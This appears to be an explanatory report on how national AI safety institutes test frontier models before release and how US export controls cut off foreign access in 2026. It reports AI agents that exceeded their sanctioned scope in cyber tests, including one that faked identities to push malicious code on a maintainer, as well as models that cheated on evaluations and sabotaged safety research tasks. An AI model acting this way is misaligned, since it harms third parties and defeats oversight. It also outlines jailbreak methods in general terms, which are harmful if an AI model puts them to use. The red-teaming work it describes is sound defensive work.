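# Who controls access to AI models across borders after national safety institutes have tested them

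## Who tests AI models before release, and who decides who may use them?

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often before release. The first opened in the United Kingdom in November 2023. The most capable models they test come from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies give the institutes access by agreement and decide for themselves whether to release the models. The US government can override the companies' decisions about foreign users. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, although the British institute had already tested both.

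### How customers reach a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. In late 2026, frontier models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Mythos series. These models write text and computer code and can also run as agents, which work through long tasks on a computer without a person prompting each step.

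A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that the developer produces through training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and never gives them to customers. A customer types into an app, or has a program send requests through an application programming interface (API), and each request carries an account's credentials. The server checks the account, runs the model and sends back the answer.

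The company that runs a model's servers can end access remotely, often within hours. It can cancel a single customer's access key, refuse accounts registered in a particular country, or stop offering the model. If a cloud company also sells the model, that company has to shut off its own copy. Placing the servers in London or Frankfurt makes little difference, because the companies that control the software there can disable it from elsewhere. A billing address and an internet connection give these companies a fair idea of where a customer is, but don't reveal the customer's nationality.

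The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's continuing permission. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A government can make such a model harder to obtain but cannot switch off copies people already have. The disputes of 2026 were about closed models.

### The British and American institutes

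The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had spent four months building. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It opened on 2 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gives its first task as setting up tests for the powerful models that companies expected to release in 2024. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration at the summit, and eleven of them also agreed with the leading developers to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Britain still relies on such cooperation for early access to models.

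The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, researching safety, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. It argued that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because these require secret knowledge, and that outsiders could not verify the results companies reported about themselves. But it also said that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not designate any system as safe, and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model. Giving it that power would take legislation.

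In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The founding paper had also listed bias, privacy and effects on democracy among the early priorities for testing.

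The American counterpart has had three names. President Biden created the US AI Safety Institute by executive order in 2023, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This followed a directive from President Trump telling the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers normally reserve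 that term for a system that outperforms humans at every task, but CAISSI deals with the same commercial models as before.

CAISI, the US centre, also works by voluntary agreement. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CIO Dive. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its remit is wider than AISI's because it includes representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This matters to foreign governments because the office that tests American models also helps to oppose their rules for those models.

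AISI is much better funded than CAISSI. According to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*, AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British sum according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a Cabinet Office statement that calls AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally". The government is praising its own agency, but the comparison with CAISSI supports the claim. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026.

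By then CAISSI had also lost two directors since April, one of them within days of his hiring, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently begun answering informally to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarised a separate report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials were moving there. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. If they are right, the people who test models in the United States are now much less separate from the people who decide what happens to those models.

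### Other countries and the network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, removing the word "safety". The United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

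The network develops testing methods, but it has no models of its own to test and no authority over anyone who does. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, members completed a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, including how to choose benchmarks and how to make results from different testers comparable. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists individual members' work on narrower problems. Singapore's institute wrote about how to test a whole product rather than only the model inside it, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to prioritize when time and computing power are short.

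Far fewer institutes test unreleased frontier models, though the UK and US bodies both do. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has claimed that the UK is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. A minister has reason to play up such access, and his claim does not rule out that a developer has shown a particular model to Japan or Singapore. But the published work of the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes covers evaluation methods and gives no sign of the regular early access that AISI has had.

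### Five separate decisions

Different people make the five decisions that come between finishing a model and supplying it to a customer abroad. Testing by a safety institute does not by itself mean that the institute has approved the model.

The developer picks the testers. Its own staff run many of the evaluations, and it may bring in private evaluation firms, whose access it can limit or end. It has much the same control over institutes' access. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release but did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

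Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test, so such a test is not a condition of release. The United States does not require a test of its own either. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A classified benchmark determines which models qualify. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration has since completed the framework.

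In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users first and widens access later. Anthropic opened the first Mythos model to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and to about 200 in June. It limited access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers also run "trusted access" schemes, which reserve a model's more dangerous capabilities for vetted users such as cyber defenders. Under the June executive order, US agencies may help a participating developer select the early partners. The order contains no criteria for the selection, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The arrangement also doesn't guarantee access to organisations outside the US, such as a British bank or a Japanese hospital.

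A developer can withdraw a model by choice, for example after finding a fault in its safeguards. It may also have to withdraw one if a government orders it to. For foreign users of American models, the relevant law is US export control.

A developer that suspended its own model can restore access at any time. If a government ordered the suspension, that government must first lift or relax the order, and the developer may then restore access for some customers before others. A safety institute can provide evidence that a fault has been fixed, but its finding does not restore access.

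In the table, "legal power" means that a public body can compel the result, and "influence" means that it can advise, ask or negotiate. The developer decides unless a public body has used a legal power.

| Decision | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests before release | Influence: AISI, by agreement | Influence: CAISSI and security agencies, by agreement | Legal power to evaluate models under the AI Act, but no approval stage before release |
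| Whether it is released | Influence: AISI's findings | Influence: voluntary review of up to 30 days | Legal duties on developers who sell in the EU |
| Who may use it | Influence: requests to developers and to Washington | Legal power over foreign access through export controls; influence over early partners | Legal power to restrict a model within the EU |
| Whether it is suspended | No general power over models; regulators can act on particular uses | Legal power over foreign access through export controls | Legal power to have a model withdrawn from the EU market |
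| When it returns | Influence: test results and diplomacy | Legal power to lift its own order | Legal power to lift its own restriction, none over a US order |

The British column has few entries because Britain has no dedicated AI statute. Ministers rely on existing regulators, such as the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, to police uses of AI within their own fields. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over the general-purpose models themselves. The Commission can use these powers to keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot oblige an American company to supply one or the US government to permit it.

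### Where the models, users and testers are

The leading closed models come mostly from companies under US jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. These companies sell to customers around the world, and the best-funded public body that tests their models is British. The British government pays for much of the testing, and British hospitals, banks and ministries may come to depend on the models, but the government has no legal control over their supply.

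British ministers know that AISI has access to unreleased models only for as long as American companies and the US government are willing to share them. In October 2026 Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and added that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries that want help with the safety of frontier models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain can lend its staff and methods freely, but it does not have the same freedom with the unreleased models.

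## What happens in a pre-release test, and where does the institute's authority end?

A pre-release test starts when a developer agrees to supply an unreleased model. The institute's staff measure what the model can do, try to get past its safeguards and report privately to the developer. They may also warn the people who defend the country's computer networks, and they publish some of their findings.

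### The agreement and the model supplied

The procedure took shape in 2024. That April, the British and American AI Safety Institutes, both since renamed, agreed to test advanced models together and to share research, staff and access to models, according to the British institute, now the AI Security Institute. In August, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then ran joint pre-release tests and published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

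Cooperation with the AI Security Institute (AISI) has remained voluntary. AISI has since added a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, in May 2026, a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It can test open-weight models without an agreement. It has tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

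The developer of a closed model chooses which version to send for testing. During training it saves copies of the model at intervals, known as checkpoints or snapshots, and these can differ in ability from the product that customers use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how this worked for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which launched on 9 June 2026 and share the same weights. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. AISI received early checkpoints of Mythos 5 to measure its hacking ability, and the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards so that it could try to break them.

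Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators a version of its model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses, so this version lets them measure its abilities better. But even cooperative developers withhold some information. AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so they have to work out a model's weaknesses mostly from its behaviour.

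Testing time can be short. AISI's published findings on Fable 5's safeguards are based on two to three days of work. At the end of June, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give the US government expanded early access to its most significant models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside the government's testers. Anthropic made no such promise to AISI in that post.

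### Testing what the model can do

To find out what a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards or use a version without them. The result shows what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards, or what a vetted partner could do with permission.

The best-known test of this kind by the AI Security Institute (AISI) was on Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two sets of tests.

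In "capture-the-flag" challenges, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests only one skill, but a real attack requires combining many.

AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

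AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because nobody was defending the simulated one and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms that would have alerted a real security team.

The figures also depend on how much computing the testers use. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving when the budget ran out, so the test probably understates what an attacker who let the model run longer could achieve. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes a success rate harder to interpret on its own.

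Results can change from one version of a model to the next. In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the range "The Last Ones" twice as often as the earlier version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system on which the earlier version had failed. The early checkpoints of Mythos 5 then matched the newer Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" but failed on "Cooling Tower".

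| Version tested | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed | AI Security Institute |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts | Shah |
| Mythos 5, early checkpoints, June 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | Not completed | Anthropic |

Ten attempts is a small number, so luck may explain part of the difference between three successes and six. But a month after the April evaluation, Mythos Preview could complete "Cooling Tower", which anyone who had read only that evaluation would have thought was beyond it.

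For Mythos 5, AISI added a harder range called "Doing Life", which had antivirus software on every machine and some other basic defences, but still no human defenders. No model has completed it. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

Testing a capable model without its safeguards can cause harm. During AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had disabled some safeguards, deliberately given the agents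 internet access and not explicitly told them what was off limits. It stopped the tests, briefed the authorities and said it knew of no real-world harm. A test in London can therefore put people in other countries at risk, and they have no say in how AISI runs it.

### Testing the safeguards

In the other half of the work, testers known as a red team leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when it looks harmful. When a request to Fable 5 was blocked, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead.

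The New York Times watched AISI's red team at work in May 2026. Four testers asked a chatbot for instructions for making a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used their own software to send it thousands of variations of the request until it complied. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

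How much a jailbreak unlocks matters more. A narrow one might produce a single answer the developer wanted to block, while a universal one works across a wide range of dangerous requests, so an attacker doesn't have to start again with each task. Testers also distinguish between getting one harmful answer and getting an agent to complete a long attack, which is harder because the classifiers have many more chances to detect it.

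The red team sends its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and tells AISI what it has done. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a case in which government testers built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic used the result to strengthen its safeguards. Developers can gain a lot from these tests, which helps explain why they volunteer.

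AISI has to keep some of this work private because a detailed account of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Findings about what a model can do are easier to share with defenders. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI publicly urged organisations to install security updates promptly, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It works on such advice with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations defend against cyberattacks.

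AISI publishes some evaluations itself, as it did with Mythos Preview, and leaves others to the developer. Its findings on Fable 5's safeguards appeared in Anthropic's system card, and as of late October 2026 its blog had no separate post about them. The card quotes AISI at some length, including passages that are awkward for Anthropic, but the public has still had to rely on Anthropic for the British government's findings about one of the year's most disputed models.

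### What the testers found in Fable 5

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent "thousands of hours in total" attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

The total doesn't show how much of that time any one group spent, or on what. About 1,000 of the hours appear to come from a public competition that paid hackers for successful jailbreaks. Participants made about 100,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, running with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for a single task. Anthropic acknowledged that they could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after the classifiers blocked them, as a real attacker might. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself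 received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

Most of the private firms also tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, found a way to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser and needed five days to adapt it to the safeguards Anthropic was about to launch. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers. This result is reassuring about amateurs who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but less so about experts who invent their own.

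AISI's experts attacked the final launch version and made faster progress. Within a few hours they found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit software flaws. After about two more days' work, they extended it to agents, which sometimes carried out several steps of a malicious task. When Anthropic released the model, they could not reliably get an agent to complete a long attack, but they were still modifying the method and thought it might succeed.

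Both accounts can be true. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. AISI had something broader than a trick for extracting one answer, but it did not meet that definition. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief test. When the US government later ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, the company issued a statement that omitted this progress and said only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

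It is less clear whether the safeguards met Anthropic's own standard. The company wrote in the system card that it expected its classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Experts got some offensive hacking help within hours, so the classifiers failed if holding up means preventing any such help. If it means preventing a universal jailbreak, AISI had not shown that they failed, but it had not been testing for long. AISI warned against using its timings to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its staff had to adapt their methods quickly to a new kind of test.

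Earlier experience also suggests caution when testers find no universal jailbreak. By January 2026 Anthropic's defences had survived 1,700 hours of attack without one, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The next month AISI published an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying the technique against the Fable safeguards and got only limited results, so Anthropic had evidently improved its defences.

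### The claim in the House of Lords

On 16 June 2026 a member of the House of Lords told a government minister that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including weaknesses that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic had released the model anyway and that voluntary cooperation was therefore not enough. The exchange is in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

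The central claim is right about Fable 5's cyber safeguards. AISI had partly bypassed them in the final version before launch, and Anthropic knew this when it released that version to the public.

"Regardless" makes Anthropic's decision to launch sound more secretive than it was. The company disclosed the finding on launch day, and the trade publication SC Media covered it in *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic had never claimed that its safeguards were perfect, only that it could make jailbreaks slow and expensive to develop and catch attackers before they used one on a large scale. That may be a poor reason to launch before a government test was finished, but Anthropic did not ignore the result.

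Nothing AISI and Anthropic published about Fable 5 supports the part of the peer's claim about dangerous substances. AISI's published findings on the safeguards cover only hacking, and Fable 5 had separate classifiers for biology and chemistry. The peer may have been thinking of the biological weapon instructions that AISI's red team obtained from a chatbot in May, but The New York Times withheld that chatbot's name. AISI keeps much of its work private, so it could have an unpublished finding about Fable 5 that supports the claim.

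Including Mythos was probably also a mistake. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards from Mythos 5 so that vetted defenders could use its hacking skills. AISI's published cyber results for the model measure those skills and include no bypass of its remaining safeguards.

The minister replied that AISI had tested both models before launch, that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators, and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own fields. She did not confirm or correct the account above, or say whether AISI had found a way round the safeguards or advised Anthropic to wait.

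AISI's finding was also separate from two other reported bypasses that month. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it. Researchers at Amazon reported another method, and Anthropic said their report preceded the US order of 12 June.

### What a test result cannot do

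A test by AISI ends with a description of what its staff found. A developer cannot pass or fail, and the result neither licenses nor forbids a release. Even the seriousness of a jailbreak is a matter of opinion. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that in June 2026 the industry had no agreed scale for it and governments had no agreed point at which to act. The company has since proposed a scale.

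The developer weighs the evidence itself. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside testers' findings contribute to its risk assessment, but one of its own officers makes the final judgement on what they mean for that assessment. For example, AISI's alignment tests of Mythos 5 looked at harmful behaviour by the model rather than misuse by customers. They found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research centre Simula. Anthropic considered this result alongside its own tests, rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, and launched the model.

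A developer can also leave AISI out of the next test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September. The June order had not ended AISI's testing of Anthropic's models, since Anthropic reported that AISI ran its cyber ranges on Claude Opus 5 in July.

Results go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their products. Anthropic adjusts Fable 5's classifiers on a different schedule from the model, and it added a new one before restoring access on 1 July. AISI's findings from early June therefore describe safeguards that Anthropic has since changed. Only another test could show whether the jailbreak still works against the new ones.

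AISI's results do not bind the US government either, as the order of 12 June showed. The minister was asked in the Lords whether repairing the safeguards would persuade the US to lift the order. She said it was not for her to discuss US export control decisions.

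## Which law lets the United States cut off foreign users of a model?

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through the Export Administration Regulations. In an alert published by National Law Review, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of these powers against a particular AI model.

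The law fairly clearly covers a copy of a model's weights. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers letting a customer send the model questions and get answers.

### What counts as an export

The statute defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology (U.S. Code, 2020). "Technology" includes information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, so the government can control design files as well as machines.

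A company exports an item by sending it out of the United States in any way, including electronically. It re-exports the item by sending it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within the same foreign country, for example when one British company gives American software to another.

A "deemed export" happens when someone in the United States releases technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person who is also in the country. BIS's *Export*, which gives the regulations' definition, counts the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a Texas company shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has in law exported them to India. BIS's *Deemed exports* describes the equivalent outside the United States, a deemed re-export.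 A firm in one foreign country that passes controlled US technology to an employee from another needs the same licence it would need to send the technology to the employee's country.

US citizens and permanent residents (green card holders) are not "foreign persons", even if they were born abroad, and neither are a few other groups that immigration law protects. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that the rules on deemed exports do not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. A company is foreign unless it is incorporated in the United States or organised to do business there. Foreign governments and their agencies, including AISI, are also foreign persons.

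### How the government can make a rule for one company

Most export controls are based on a public list, in which BIS sorts goods, software and technology into numbered categories. A company looks up its product to see which countries it needs a licence to export to.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. The 2018 Act, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, allows the department to tell people that they need a licence "individually by specific notice". Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis by a University of Minnesota law professor.

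A company can apply for permission under a licence requirement, so the requirement is not formally a ban, but it can amount to one in practice. Under the regulation used against Anthropic, officials start from a presumption that they will refuse the application. A company that carries on without a licence risks criminal and civil penalties.

### What the letter of 12 June cited

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to send Fable 5 or Mythos 5 outside the United States, or to supply either model to a "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He gave no reason. The requirement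 would last until further notice, and Anthropic could apply for a licence through the department's online portal, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which is part of the 2018 Act, but neither applies easily to cutting off a model's foreign users.

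BIS created the controls on foreign military intelligence in Section 744.22 in January 2021, through *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries such as Iran and North Korea. It allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach those countries' military intelligence agencies or support their work on weapons and other military equipment. Britain, France, Japan and Canada are not on the list.

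The department's best answer is probably "diversion", meaning that an item goes to an acceptable customer but ends up with an unacceptable one. Someone in Moscow could use an account registered in London, and Anthropic might not notice. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in a second letter, on 26 June, that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", which fits this reading. But it is hard to call a restriction on every foreign person a control on "specific exports". Lutnick also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would make possible, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out.

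The statutory provision authorises interim controls on emerging technology and expressly allows the department to impose them by informing one person. But the text ties these controls to technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and a period of public comment. It sets this limit even though a defender of the order could say that an interim control is of little use if officials must finish the process first.

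On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the process, what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk, and who had carried out the technical tests. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Another limit in the provision has had less attention. In the copy on FindLaw, it bars the department from using this power over technology described in section 1702(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions. Section 1702(b) protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from trade restrictions. The section of the statute that Lutnick cited refers directly to this protection, although the Harvard essay treats it as something that sanctions law has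 and the export regulations lack. The essay may be right about the regulations generally. It is unsettled whether an AI model or its answers are informational materials, but a company that sued over the order argues that they are.

### Does a customer receive the model?

A customer of a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that export law developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item and is therefore poorly suited to a service that runs continuously.

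The weights themselves are easier to classify as exports. A company that copies them to a data centre abroad is exporting them in the ordinary sense, and giving them to a foreign employee in San Francisco is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein notes that a control limited to weights would not have affected ordinary customers, but could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the model's safeguards.

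The department's earlier guidance counts against treating ordinary use of a model as an export. According to the Harvard essay, the department had classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In a 2016 rule, it also explained that a person does not necessarily receive technology by "merely seeing an item briefly", and that being able to access technology is not a release, because that alone does not reveal it.

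In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put the weights of some advanced models on the control list and capped chip exports to many countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, saying that it had "stifled American innovation". As a result, the control list had no category for model weights in June 2026, so Lutnick used a letter to one company instead. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not cover such use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have.

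*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out the government's case. Export controls have long applied to software and intangible technology, and a model that can find and exploit software flaws has obvious military uses. If officials think a jailbreak has given foreigners access to those abilities, it is cautious to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. These are reasons for a government to want this power, but they don't show that Congress granted it over hosted services.

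A more technical argument concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If a customer can extract much of what a model can do, using it looks more like receiving it. The Harvard essay responds that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It would be odd if the possibility of laborious copying counted for AI models but not for other programs.

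The government could instead focus on the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use other items, so working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the customer plainly receives them. Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible for some dangerous answers, but Fable 5 also drafts emails and summarises documents. To justify a complete ban on foreign access, the department would have to show that the safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter named the models but did not specify any kind of answer.

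Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption for software that is already widely available. The claim would be stronger for Fable 5, which had been open to hundreds of millions of people, than for Mythos 5, which had been available only to vetted partners. But it fits poorly with the argument that customers never receive the model, because it is hard to say that a company has widely distributed software that nobody outside the company has.

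On balance, the government has a good legal case for controlling model weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use. That weakness did not help foreign customers in June, because Anthropic complied within hours.

### One firm under the order

The table shows how the reported wording of the letter would apply to a hypothetical London company, assuming that using the model counts as exporting it. The company has British and American engineers, and its Texas office employs an Indian engineer on a work visa and an American. It also has an automated tool that sends new code to Fable 5 for checking.

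| User | Barred? | What the firm would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| British engineer in London | Yes, as a foreign person in a foreign country | Nothing that would restore access while she works in London |
| American engineer in London | Yes, because Britain is a foreign destination | Where he is working and which company holds the account |
| Indian engineer in Texas | Yes, as a foreign person | Whether he has a green card, which would exempt him |
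| American engineer in Texas | No, if a US company holds the account | Her status, and whether the Texas office is a separate US company |
| Automated tool | Depends on where it runs and who uses it | Who can trigger it, where the answers go and which model it calls |

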